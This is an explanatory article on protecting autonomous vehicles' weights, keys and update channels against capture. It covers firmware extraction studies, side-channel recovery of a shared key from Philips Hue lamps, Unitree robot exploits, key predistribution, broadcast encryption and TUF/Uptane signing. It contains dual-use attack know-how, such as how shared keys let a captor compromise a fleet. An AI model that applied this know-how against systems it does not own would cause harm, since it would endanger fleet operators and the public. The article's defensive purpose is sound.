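# Protecting an autonomous system's weights and software update channel against capture and reverse engineering

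## What a captured unit contains and what its captor can do with it

Drones, delivery robots, driverless cars and underwater vehicles carry their software, and usually some secrets that connect them to their operator, into places the operator does not control. Someone hostile can steal one, shoot it down or pull it out of the sea, and then take it apart. The things on board that matter most are the *weights*, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a neural network behaves, and the machine's part of the *update channel*. The update channel is everything between the developer and the machine that can change its software or weights, including signing keys, servers, radio links and the checks on board. A *unit* is one deployed machine, its *fleet* is every machine that runs the same software under the same operator or maker, and the *captor* is whoever holds a unit against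 its operator's wishes.

On 8 September 2026 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) announced that it had captured an American underwater vehicle at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The vehicle was a Dive-LD, a 19-foot model that the California company Anduril sells for about $2.5 million. The IRGC's navy said it had "trapped" one of the most modern American submarines, Military Times reported. *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Captain Tim Hawkins of US Central Command, who said the vehicle was an older model that had malfunctioned while surveying, had drifted for more than a day, and "neither collected sensitive data nor carried any classified sonar or radar equipment". Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, confirmed the loss in a post that appears in Townhall's *Iran Captured an Unmanned American Submarine* (2026). He called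 the Dive-LD "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, and said Anduril had designed it for waters "where capture is an expected possibility".

Iranian state media put the value much higher. Press TV's *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) listed navigation data and seabed intelligence among what the capture could expose. On 22 September an IRGC spokesman said that reverse engineering would begin, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026). Both governments had obvious reasons to overstate or understate the vehicle's value, and neither has published what was in its memory. A survey vehicle presumably holds some survey data, but whether that data is sensitive is a judgement, and Hawkins did not give the reasoning behind his conclusion.

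Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Military Times' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026) that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems" but that the software carries built-in defences. Details of those defences are not public. The Israeli channel i24NEWS, in *كيف نجحت إيران في السيطرة على روبوت تجسس أمريكي سري؟*, attributed to the Pentagon a claim that the vehicle's encryption keys and software erased themselves the moment it lost its connection. The channel named no official, and Hawkins did not mention a wipe to Vincent. Erasing everything when the connection drops would also be a strange rule for an underwater vehicle, because radio barely penetrates seawater and a submerged vehicle is out of contact for much of its working life.

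The usual precedent is the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone that Iran captured in 2011. President Obama publicly asked for it back. Iran later claimed to have reverse-engineered it and unveiled aircraft that, according to Military Times, appeared to draw heavily on its design. This supports Clark on the mechanics but is little evidence about software either way, since an aircraft can resemble the RQ-170 without running any of its code.

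A captured unit's software is harder to copy than its hull only if someone has protected it. In July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone, flying without a pilot, killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, in the wreckage. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, the computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read the terrain images the drone navigated by and the code that told it which objects to attack.

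### What is on board

Some of a captured unit's contents are useful only against that unit, but others are identical in every machine the maker has shipped, so a captor who extracts them may be able to harm those machines too.

| What the unit holds | What it yields over that unit | What it yields over the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware: the stored software that starts and runs the hardware | How the unit starts, navigates and checks updates, and where its bugs are | The same bugs in every unit on the same version |
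| Weights | A working copy of the model, to run and test at leisure | The errors of that model, wherever other units carry it |
| Mission data: maps, routes, recordings, target lists | Where the unit went and what it was looking for | Clues to other units' routes, and any maps or targets they share |
| Verification key: the public half of a signing pair | Nothing from reading it; a captor who can replace it can make the unit accept other software | Nothing |
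| Shared secret key, if the design uses one | The power to forge whatever the unit accepts under that key | The same power over every unit that holds the same key |
| Radio credentials | A place on the network under that unit's name, until the operator cancels it | With a network-wide key, the ability to listen in or to pose as any unit |
| Cloud credentials: the password or private key for the operator's servers | That unit's account | Whatever the servers allow one account to see or change |

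The radio credentials in a captured unit can be ordinary SIM cards. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* describes a Ukrainian intelligence report with pictures of eight SIM cards. Știrile ProTV's *Piese americane și europene fabricate în 2026, găsite într-o dronă rusească* adds that they came from a Lithuanian operator and that a drone can use the mobile network to report its position. A SIM card stores a secret key that it shares with the phone company. Whoever holds the card can impersonate only that subscriber, and only until the company blocks it. A designer wants roughly the same limits on every secret in the unit.

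### Encryption, shared keys and signatures

The two key rows of the table look alike but have very different consequences. To see why, suppose a maker wants to send its vehicles one new setting, a speed limit of 4 knots.

With *encryption*, the maker and the vehicle share a secret number, say 8. To send a limit of 4, the maker adds 8 and transmits 12, and the vehicle subtracts 8 to recover the 4. An eavesdropper sees only the 12. But if someone changes the 12 to 13 on the way, the vehicle reads a limit of 5 and can't tell that it was altered, because encryption alone hides a message without proving where it came from.

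*Shared-key authentication* supplies that proof with a second secret, say 5. The maker sends the 4 along with a tag: multiply the setting by 5, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, which gives 20. The vehicle repeats the sum and compares. A stranger who changes the setting to 9 does not know that the tag must now be 12 (45 less 33). A captor who has read the 5 out of a vehicle does know. The vehicle needs the secret in order to check, and the same secret makes new tags. (In the toy anyone could work the 5 out from the message and its tag. Real schemes use functions that nobody knows how to run backwards.)

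A *digital signature* splits the secret in two. The maker keeps the number 7 at home and publishes the numbers 3 and 33. To sign the setting, the maker raises it to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

The vehicle raises the signature to the power 3 and does the same:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back the setting, 4.

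To pass off a limit of 9, a forger needs a number whose cube leaves remainder 9 when divided by 33. The maker can use the secret 7 to find that number, 15, at once. The vehicle has never held the 7, so a forger cannot extract it from a captured one. With numbers this small, a forger can still try all 33 candidates, or factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the 7. In RSA, the scheme this example imitates, the number in place of 33 has 600 digits or more, and the scheme is secure only as long as nobody can find its factors. An update file is far too long to sign directly, so a real maker signs a short fingerprint of it, which changes if any bit of the file changes.

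So a unit that only checks signatures doesn't need to store the key that creates them. A captor who reads all of its memory will learn the public key, 3 and 33, which the maker could have published.

This is the most important fact about protecting a fleet, but it has limits. Signing does not hide an update's contents, so a captor can read any signed update that isn't encrypted. The verification key need not be secret, but it must be protected from alteration, since a captor who replaces it can sign updates that the unit will accept. Many units also need a private key to prove their identity, for instance when logging in to a server. The best a designer can do is to make sure that each such key authenticates only that unit.

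### Three things a captor may want

A captor may want to learn the system's design, reprogram the captured unit, or reprogram or deceive units that haven't been captured. Protection against one of these can be useless against another, but discussions of captured drones tend to conflate them.

A captor who can access the unit's memory, and the keys if the maker encrypted it, can read the design and use it to copy the system, develop a countermeasure or find bugs. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage was useful mainly in this way. Investigators learned what the drones were looking for, but the drones carried no radio antennas, so the wreckage gave them no link to the others in the air.

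Rewriting the captured unit means getting it to run the captor's own software. No defence can prevent this entirely, because the captor can always replace the computer. A Dive-LD hull fitted with Iranian electronics would still work as a submarine. The defender can hope to stop a rewritten unit from passing as a genuine one. Control of the original computer is more useful to the captor than the hull, because software running on that computer may be able to use keys that the captor could never read directly. This is why it mattered that researchers gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer on a bench.

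The loss of one machine becomes a disaster when the captor can use it to reach the rest of the fleet, which can happen in several ways. The captor can forge an update using the developer's signing key or a shared key like the one researchers recovered from a single Philips Hue lamp. The captor can also exploit a bug in the code that checks updates, since every unit on that version has the same bug. The captor can pose as the lost unit and send false reports to its operator or neighbouring units. Without changing any software, the captor can also study the weights to find scenes and sounds that the model misreads, then use them to deceive other units. Signatures do not prevent this last attack, because the deceived units are running exactly what the developer signed.

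### What to assume about the captor

A sound design assumes that the captor has unlimited time and won't be interrupted. Two weeks after the Dive-LD's capture, the IRGC was only announcing the start of its study. IRGC adviser Ali Balali has also described a detailed study of equipment seized in conflicts involving the United States and Israel, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *IRGC*.

It also assumes repeated attempts on several units. A captor can try again after a failed attempt unless the attempt destroyed the chip, and fleets that operate in dangerous places lose more than one machine. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* describes a government laboratory whose staff dismantle one recovered drone after another, map the internal systems, trace the parts to their manufacturers and reconstruct what each part does. If ten chips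 share a secret, an attack that breaks nine of them and extracts the secret from the tenth has succeeded.

Finally, the captor can run as many test inputs through the model as they like. A company that serves a model over the internet can count a customer's queries and close the account, but the operator of a captured unit cannot see what pictures or sonar recordings the captor feeds the model on a bench.

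Even under these harsh assumptions, the captor does not start with the developer's signing key, provided that key was never stored on a unit sent to sea. Meanwhile, the operator can cancel the lost unit's credentials and change any secrets it shared with other units.

Security should therefore not depend on keeping the design secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, made this a rule for military ciphers in 1883, requiring that a system be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, so that only the key has to stay secret. A key is short and an operator can replace it, whereas the design is in every unit, is known to suppliers and former staff, and takes months or years to replace.

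Obscurity can help protect a design that changes often. The Ukrainian researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure takes them four to six months, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. At that pace a design can be out of date before anyone has finished exploiting it, partly because obscurity slows them down. But a captor can use a stolen fleet-wide key the day they read it, too soon for any redesign to help. Weights are as widely distributed as a design and as damaging to lose as a key, and replacing them may mean training a new model. It therefore makes sense to encrypt them and also to plan for a captor eventually reading them.

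### An unprotected product

*A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho, 2026) gives a sense of what a captor meets when the maker has taken none of these precautions. The researchers tried to copy the firmware from three inexpensive Holy Stone quadcopters with cheap, commercially available tools.

Two of the three drones gave complete images, of 16 and 8 mebibytes. About half to three quarters of attempts succeeded, depending on how the researchers made contact with the memory chip, and every successful read of a given model matched the others bit for bit. The failures on these two models were mostly mechanical, such as a slipped clip. More than ten attempts on the third drone, the HS360S, produced copies that disagreed with one another and were mostly blank. The researchers attribute this to unstable contact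 and poor signals, so it is not evidence that the HS360S had better protection.

They then had to establish that the copies were real and their contents unencrypted. One test measured entropy, or how unpredictable the bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8 bits per byte. Encrypted data scores close to 8, and compressed data also scores high. The HS175D's image averaged 6.576, with 81.3% of its blocks above 7. Those high scores could have come from encryption or compression, but a standard analysis tool found compressed files in familiar formats: a bootloader, a Linux kernel and a file system with 1,054 entries. The HS720's image held human-readable configuration and network files.

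More and colleagues found no encrypted firmware and no signed start-up stages in either image. They also tried the HS175D's debug port, which engineers use to inspect a chip during development, and found the chip's protection against readout switched off. The drone's processor supports a *trusted execution environment*, an area meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine, but the software for that area was stored unencrypted in the external memory chip with everything else. An automated scan of the image took about seven hours and found many known vulnerabilities in old components. Most of the programs lacked the routine defences that make such bugs harder to exploit.

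The study covers only three toy drones from one vendor and is limited to reading their contents. The researchers did not load altered firmware onto a drone or test whether one drone's contents would give them access to another, and they left rollback protection and run-time checks out of scope. The HS175D would probably run a modified image, since they found no signed start-up stage. The known bugs would be present in any other HS175D running the same firmware version.

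## Keys shared by the fleet and keys unique to one unit

The standard example of a fleet-wide key failing is the Philips Hue lamp. These lamps receive commands and software updates over ZigBee, a short-range radio standard for household devices, and every lamp of a given type held the same secret key for decrypting and checking its updates. In *IoT Goes Nuclear*, Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues (2017) extracted that key with equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. They could then write firmware that any lamp of that type would accept as coming from Philips.

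The key was for AES-CCM, a sound and widely used scheme. AES is the cipher, and CCM is a way of using it so that one secret key provides both encryption and shared-key authentication. The researchers extracted the key from hardware that had to contain it, without breaking AES or CCM. They used a *side channel*, which is information that a chip leaks through its power use, electromagnetic emission or timing. They didn't need to see a genuine update, so keeping the update files private would not have helped Philips.

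A forged update still has to reach a lamp, which normally accepts commands only from its own household network. Touchlink, part of the ZigBee Light Link protocol, lets a controller claim a lamp, and a proximity test is meant to limit this to nearby controllers. The researchers found a major bug in the implementation that let them move installed lamps onto their own network. They made lamps at their institute flicker from a car more than 70 metres away. In another test, they hung their equipment from a drone, and lamps in an office building began to respond just after it took off 350 metres away.

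Alone, the Touchlink bug would have let a stranger interfere with the lights, and the key would have let people reprogram only lamps they already controlled. Together they made a worm possible, because every lamp contains the radio needed to attack its neighbours. Malicious firmware could also block all later updates, and the damage would then be permanent because nobody can reprogram such a lamp without taking it apart. Unsold lamps with the old firmware would be open to infection as soon as someone plugged them in.

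### How many lamps it takes

Ronen and colleagues estimated how many lamps a city needs before one infected lamp can reach most of the others. They used percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points form a connected whole.

Suppose *N* lamps lie at random over an area *A*, and an infected lamp can reach any other within a distance *D*. Draw a disc of diameter *D* around each lamp. Two lamps can infect each other when their discs touch. With few lamps the discs form small islands, and an infection dies out at the shore of the island where it began. As the number grows, the islands merge quite suddenly into one that spans the city. This happens when the areas of all the discs, added up without subtracting overlaps, come to about 1.128 times the area of the city:

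N = 1.128A / (π(D/2)²)

Paris covers about 105 square kilometres, or 105,000,000 square metres. If *D* is 100 metres, each disc covers 7,854 square metres, so

N = 1.128 × 105,000,000 / 7,854 ≈ 15,080.

The researchers put the figure at about 15,000 and thought the city had almost certainly passed it. At that density, a lamp has on average only four or five others within 100 metres.

This is a rough estimate. Halving the range to 50 metres quadruples the threshold to about 60,000 lamps, and real lamps cluster in homes and offices instead of being scattered at random. The researchers verified the infection on real lamps but only calculated its spread through a city. Drones and robots are rarely packed as densely as light bulbs, but they move around, and many connect through their operator's network at any distance, so being below the threshold is little reassurance.

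Philips confirmed the Touchlink bug and fixed it with an update. An attack could no longer spread from lamp to lamp that way, but the update could not make the key secret again.

### Replacing the shared key

Had Philips signed its updates and given the lamps only the public verification key, the same measurements would not have let anyone forge one.

Checking signatures on updates uses little of a small device's battery. *A Key-Management Scheme for Distributed Sensor Networks* (Eschenauer and Gligor, 2002) cites measurements on a mid-range processor of the time. Making a 1,024-bit RSA signature took about 840 millijoules, roughly 8,000 times as much as encrypting the same amount of data with AES. A unit that receives updates only has to check signatures, which uses the RSA public-key operation and took 42 millijoules. An ordinary AA battery holds something like 10,000 joules, enough for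 more than 200,000 such checks. The traditional objection that signatures use too much energy for small devices was therefore reasonable for signing every message between sensors, but poor for signing an update that arrives a few times a year.

For the secrets that still have to live on the unit, such as a login key or the key that decrypts its updates, the repair is to give each unit a different one, which the maker can do without keeping a long list. The factory holds one master secret *M* and computes the key for unit *i* from that unit's serial number:

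Kᵢ = F(M, IDᵢ)

*F* is a keyed one-way function such as HMAC, which is easy to compute with *M* but has unpredictable output without it. The factory writes *Kᵢ* into the unit, but never *M*. When unit 4,017 connects and gives its serial number, the server recomputes the same key. A captor who takes the unit apart learns K₄₀₁₇, and probably knows the serial number and the function too, but can't derive *M* or K₄₀₁₈ from them, even with the keys from a thousand more captured units.

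Under this scheme, anyone who copies *M* can compute every key the factory has ever issued, and the maker would then have to re-key the whole fleet. A maker can limit this risk by using a different master secret for each production batch and keeping each one in a hardware module that computes *F* without releasing *M*. Alternatively, each unit can generate its own private key and give the server only the public half, so a thief who steals the server's database can't use it to impersonate a unit. This isolates units from one another better and is probably the right choice for those that can handle the computation.

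Unique keys don't protect the rest of the fleet if each unit computes its key from a master secret that it also stores. A captor who extracts that secret from one unit can work out the keys of all the others.

MAVLink, a protocol that many small drones use to talk to a ground station, has a "message signing" feature that, despite its name, authenticates commands with a shared key rather than a public-key signature. If the autopilot leaves that key readable in its storage, anyone who recovers the drone can forge commands to every aircraft that the operator loaded with the same key. Giving each aircraft its own key limits forged commands to the captured drone.

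### Units that must talk to each other

Derived keys suit a unit that communicates with a server, because the server can compute the unit's key. Two underwater vehicles that meet out of contact with shore don't have each other's keys, and neither should hold *M*, which they would need to compute them.

Vehicles today usually authenticate each other with certificates. A certificate is the maker's signature on a unit's identity and public key. Two vehicles exchange certificates, each proves that it holds the matching private key, and they agree on a new secret for the conversation. Any machine that can run a neural network has enough computing power to do this easily. A captor who extracts the private key from one vehicle can impersonate only that vehicle.

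Researchers in the early 2000s did not have that option for networks of tiny battery-powered sensors, but their work is still useful because it quantifies the drawbacks of different ways to share keys. Eschenauer and Gligor rejected the easy solution, a single mission key in every node, because one capture may expose the whole network and the operator cannot cancel one node's key without cancelling everyone's. The alternative was to give every pair of nodes its own key. In a network of 10,000 nodes, each node would store 9,999 keys, and the network would use about 50 million distinct keys. Eschenauer and Gligor estimated the storage at about 80 kilobytes per node, a serious obstacle then but trivial for a drone now. Their other objection, that adding a node means sending new keys to all the existing ones, holds up better today.

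"A Key-Management Scheme for Distributed Sensor Networks" (Eschenauer and Gligor, 2002) proposed *key predistribution*. Before deployment, the operator generates a large pool of *P* random keys and loads each node with a ring of *k* keys from that pool. Neighbours that share a key use it to secure their link, and those that don't can ask intermediate nodes to pass a new key between them. The paper calculated that rings of 250 keys from a pool of 100,000 would almost certainly connect a network of 10,000 nodes, even though the chance that any two nodes share a key is slightly less than half.

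The price is that a key on a captured ring may also protect a link between two nodes that nobody has touched. Any given key escapes one capture with probability 1 − k/P, and it escapes *x* captures with that probability raised to the power *x*. So the share of other links that the captor can read is

1 − (1 − k/P)ˣ.

With k = 200 and P = 100,000, capturing one node exposes 0.2% of the links elsewhere in the network. Capturing fifty exposes 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%, capturing a hundred exposes 18%, and exposing half takes about 346. These percentages don't depend on the size of the network. *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks* (Chan, Perrig and Song, 2003) points out that fifty nodes are only 0.5% of a network of 10,000, so the captor gets a large return for a modest effort.

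Chan and colleagues tried several improvements to this scheme. One was to require two common keys per link instead of one, which halves the exposure after fifty captures to 4.74%. But the pool must be smaller, roughly 34,000 keys in this example, for neighbours to share two keys often enough, so each capture reveals a larger fraction of it. Beyond about 130 captures, the two-key version exposes more than the one-key version. It may still be worthwhile because it offers better protection when only a few nodes are captured, and a loss that small can be mistaken for breakdowns in a way that the loss of a hundred can't.

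Another improvement strengthens a link after the nodes have set it up. One node sends the other several random numbers by separate routes through common neighbours, and both mix all of them into the key. If a captor can read any given link with probability 0.1, the chance of reading a route of two links is 0.19. To break a link reinforced through three neighbours, the captor must read the original link and all three routes:

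0.1 × 0.19³ ≈ 0.00069, or about 1 in 1,458.

Setting up keys this way takes about ten times as much radio traffic, which may be too much for a vehicle on a slow or easily detected link.

They also proposed going back to keys that belong to exactly two nodes, but giving each node only a random selection of partners. In this *random pairwise* scheme, capturing nodes reveals nothing about links between the remaining nodes, no matter how many are captured. Each node can also verify which node it is talking to. A key from a common pool proves only that the other party has some ring containing it, so a captor can use one ring to populate the network with clones. But if a node using the pairwise scheme can store 200 keys and must be able to talk to a third of the others, the network can have only about 600 nodes.

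That is not a drawback for most vehicle fleets, because a few hundred units with modern memory can each store a separate key shared with each of the others. I think the pool is worth using only where nodes are very numerous and have very limited hardware.

Cancelling a captured key ring is simple in principle. A controller broadcasts a signed list of the ring's key identifiers, and every node deletes any of those keys that it holds. This breaks some links between uncaptured nodes, which then have to find another common key. The captured keys keep working until the operator learns of the capture and cancels them.

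### Sending to everyone except the captured units

An operator also needs to send secrets, such as a new mission key or the key that decrypts an update, to all the units it hasn't lost at once. If each unit has its own key, the operator can encrypt the secret separately for each one, but the message's length then grows with the size of the fleet. *Broadcast encryption* makes it grow with the number of lost units instead.

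*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) gives two methods that are still the natural starting point. Both arrange the units as the leaves of a binary tree. In the simpler method, *complete subtree*, a fleet of eight has one key for the whole fleet, one for each half (units 1–4 and 5–8), one for each pair (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8) and one for each unit. Each unit stores the keys of every group it belongs to, so unit 3 stores its own key and the keys for units 3–4, units 1–4 and the whole fleet.

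Suppose someone captures unit 3, so those four keys are no longer safe. The operator makes three encrypted copies of the new secret, one under the key shared by units 5–8, one under the key shared by units 1–2 and one under unit 4's own key. Every unit except unit 3 can decrypt one of these copies. In general, a fleet of *N* units with *r* revoked needs at most about r log₂(N/r) encrypted copies, and each unit stores about log₂N keys.

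The other method, *subset difference*, uses groups of the form "everyone under this branch except everyone under that smaller branch". If unit 3 is captured, "everyone except unit 3" is a single group, so one encrypted copy is enough. Revoking *r* units takes at most 2r − 1 copies. Each unit belongs to too many groups to store a key for each, so it stores about ½(log₂N)² starting values and computes the keys from them with a one-way function. These values let a unit compute the key of every group that includes it, but not the key of any group that excludes it.

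For a fleet of 65,536 units with 64 of them captured, and keys of 16 bytes, the costs work out as follows.

| Method | Secrets stored in each unit | Encrypted copies in the message, at most | Size of those copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each unit | 1 | 65,472 | about 1 megabyte |
| Complete subtree | 16 | 640 | about 10 kilobytes |
| Subset difference | 128 | 127 | about 2 kilobytes |

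At 1,000 bits a second, a plausible rate for an underwater acoustic link, the megabyte would take more than two hours to send and the two kilobytes about 16 seconds.

Both methods work for *stateless* receivers, which may have missed earlier messages. A vehicle that surfaces after a month under the ice can decrypt the latest broadcast with the keys installed at the factory. Revoked units stay excluded even if the captor pools all their secrets. Naor and colleagues also show how the operator can test a counterfeit receiver built from stolen keys and trace whose keys it contains. The subset difference method has been widely used commercially, and Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm*, attribute its popularity to AACS, the copy-protection standard for video discs.

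Broadcast encryption has two limits that matter for a fleet. It cannot take back what a captured unit was entitled to read, so a captor who recorded earlier broadcasts can decrypt them with the unit's keys. Like any encryption, it also does not prove who sent the message, so the operator has to sign the broadcast.

### Unitree's robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent failures have involved problems more basic than these trade-offs. Unitree is a Chinese company whose walking robots are common in laboratories because they are fairly cheap. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes UniPwn, a vulnerability that the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

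The Unitree robots let an owner set up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and they protected that exchange with a key built into every robot's software. A robot treated anyone who could encrypt a fixed word with the key as an authorised user. A separate bug then let that user run commands through the Wi-Fi settings with full control of the robot. Because the robots shared the key, anyone within Bluetooth range, or even another robot, could exploit a bug that only owners could otherwise have reached. The researchers published a demonstration that only rebooted a robot, but they warned that an infected robot could scan for others and compromise them automatically.

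Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May and say it stopped answering in July. On 29 September the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

The G1 had another fleet-wide key, for its configuration files. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recovered it from a program on the robot and confirmed that several G1s used the same one. They only partly reversed a further layer of scrambling beneath that encryption. They call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table also lists it as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their own findings.

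The closest parallel to the Hue lamps became public in February 2026. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports another discovery by Makris, that Unitree encrypted its update packages with a key the robot computes from a number inside the package and constants inside the update program. Anyone who has the files can get both, whereas the Hue researchers had to measure a chip to get their key. The robot treats any correctly formatted package as genuine, so a person who knows the constants can alter the whole operating system and have the robot accept it.

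The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current models. When AHA! published, there was no publicly known way to get such a package onto someone else's robot without the owner noticing, so an attacker would have needed another vulnerability to exploit the flaw remotely. AHA! suggested fixing it with signature checks. It did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports.

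By then the G1's Bluetooth interface apparently used a separate key for each robot, which should have been a large improvement. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme showed, in work he called UniBLEed, that attackers could still obtain these keys. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's cloud server could decrypt. That design was reasonable, but the server decrypted the key for anyone with a free account, without checking that the account owned the robot. An attacker could therefore get the key of any G1 in range, then use further bugs to take full control of the robot.

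Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots and showed one robot attacking another, though only when both were in the same room, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes a static key that the G1 kept in a file any program on board could read.

Unitree responded much better this time, adding the ownership check to its server in July, before Laflamme published, and paying him $5,000. The check should also hinder a worm, because an infected robot can no longer get its neighbours' keys from the server. The bugs on the robot itself take longer to fix. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them, and noted that owners could still recover the keys of their own robots.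 Хакер adds that a key obtained before the July change can still be used in an attack. A robot whose key has leaked therefore stays exposed until Unitree replaces the key or fixes the robot's bugs.

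## Signing updates so that one stolen key is not enough

If units hold only verification keys, capturing one does not expose the signing key. But a thief who steals the signing key from the developer can reprogram the whole fleet without capturing a unit. This risk is realistic because attackers often break into the servers that distribute software. *Uptane*, by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, lists seventeen organisations and projects whose repositories attackers had compromised at least once, including Microsoft, Adobe, GitHub and Debian.

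A developer can keep a signing key *offline*, for instance on a USB stick in a safe. A person then has to fetch it for every signature, so the developer can't automatically choose different updates for different vehicles. An *online* key sits on the server and signs on demand, but an intruder on the server can use it too. Hardware security modules, which sign without revealing the key, don't prevent this. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos, 2018) points out that an intruder doesn't need to copy the key if the module will sign whatever the server sends it.

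The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software repositories that divides signing among several keys, so a thief needs more than one of them to do serious harm. Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles.

### One update and its four kinds of signature

Suppose a company wants to update its underwater survey vehicles to version 12 of their firmware and version 7 of the weights for the model that recognises objects on sonar. A build server compiles the firmware and converts the trained weights into a format that the vehicle's processor can run. The company then signs small *metadata* files that describe these two large files. TUF divides the metadata among four *roles*, each with its own keys.

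*Targets* metadata gives the length and fingerprint of each file. The vehicle computes the fingerprint of each file it downloads and rejects the file if the two fingerprints differ, which stops forgeries. It also stops downloading when it reaches the stated length, so a malicious server can't fill its storage with endless data. The targets role can delegate signing to the firmware team for firmware and to the model team for weights, so that neither team's key works for the other's files.

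*Snapshot* metadata lists the current version of every targets file. Without it, an attacker who controlled the server could offer firmware 12 with weights 6, and both would have genuine signatures. If firmware 12 scales the sonar image differently from firmware 11, the old weights would get inputs unlike those they were trained on. A snapshot that lists firmware 12 with weights 7 prevents this *mix-and-match attack*.

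*Timestamp* metadata is a small file containing the fingerprint of the latest snapshot. The server signs a new one often, and each expires soon. In a *freeze attack*, an attacker keeps replaying old files so that a vehicle stays on software with a known vulnerability. Once the timestamp expires, the vehicle can tell that something is wrong, though it still lacks the update. According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, this file has its own key because the server must sign it automatically, which puts that key at high risk, while the snapshot key can stay offline.

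*Root* metadata lists the keys for all four roles and the number of signatures each role requires. The vehicle leaves the factory with a copy, and the developer uses the root keys to replace any other key if it is stolen.

Every metadata file also has a version number, and the vehicle rejects any file with a number lower than the last one it accepted. This prevents an attacker from replaying an old file, but it also makes possible the *fast-forward attack* that The Update Framework's *Security* describes. The attacker publishes an enormously high version number, so every genuine update afterwards looks out of date. Under Uptane, replacing the snapshot and timestamp keys also makes units discard the old snapshot, so the developer can restart the version numbering.

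Expiry dates work only if the vehicle's clock is right. An attacker who can set the clock back can make expired files look current, and one who can set it forward can make all files look expired, which stops the vehicle from updating. Uptane's deployment guide therefore advises against taking the time from civilian GPS, which is easy to fake. It suggests that root metadata last about a year and that files signed by online keys last about a day. A day is reasonable for a car, but a vehicle that spends weeks under water needs longer expiry periods.

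### Uptane's two repositories

A car contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different software. Kuppusamy and colleagues developed Uptane with the manufacturers and suppliers responsible for 78% of the vehicles on American roads. These companies wanted to choose updates for each car automatically without relying entirely on an online key. A fleet of drones with different sensors and missions has much the same problem.

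Uptane uses two repositories. The *image repository* holds every genuine file, and people sign its targets metadata with offline keys, perhaps every two weeks or every month. The *director repository* decides what each vehicle should install, and it signs those decisions automatically with online keys. For the survey vehicle, an update would go like this:

1. Each computer on board signs a report of what it is running, using a key that no other computer has. The vehicle's main computer, the *primary*, sends these reports to the director.
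2. The director looks the vehicle up in its inventory, works out which versions are compatible, and signs an instruction. The instruction gives the serial number of each computer and the name, length and fingerprint of the file it should install.
3. The primary checks the director's metadata, then downloads and checks the image repository's metadata.
4. The primary looks for the same file name in both and compares the lengths and fingerprints. If they differ, it stops.
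5. It downloads the files, checks them against the metadata and passes them to the other computers, the *secondaries*, which run their own checks before installing.

An attacker who steals the director's keys can therefore only choose among genuine files. Stealing the image repository's keys lets an attacker sign a malicious file, but the director will not instruct any vehicle to install it, provided that the director has its own record of the genuine fingerprints. That protection is lost if the director copies the fingerprints from the image repository. Uptane's deployment guide treats the theft of image repository keys as much more serious than the theft of director keys.

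Every primary must check both repositories, which is called *full verification*. A very weak computer, such as a motor controller, may only manage *partial verification*, which means checking one signature from the director. It depends on the primary to have compared the two repositories. The following table combines the analyses in the two *Uptane* papers with the key arrangement the current guide recommends. "Stolen" means the attacker has enough of a role's keys to sign for it.

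| Stolen keys | Computer with full verification | Computer with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the attacker controls the network | The attacker can block updates and read any that the developer did not encrypt | The same |
| The director's online keys | The attacker can withhold updates or install genuine versions that don't work together | The same if the primary is sound; any software if the attacker controls the primary |
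| Both repositories' online keys and one supplier's offline keys | Any software, on that supplier's parts | The same if the primary is sound; any software on any part if the attacker controls the primary |
| Both repositories' online keys and the image repository's main targets keys | Any software, on every part | The same |
| Both repositories' root keys | Any software, and the attacker can replace the developer's keys | The same |

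An attacker who captures a unit gains at most what the top row describes, because none of these signing keys are stored on board. With the unit's own report keys, the attacker can at most send the director false reports about that unit.

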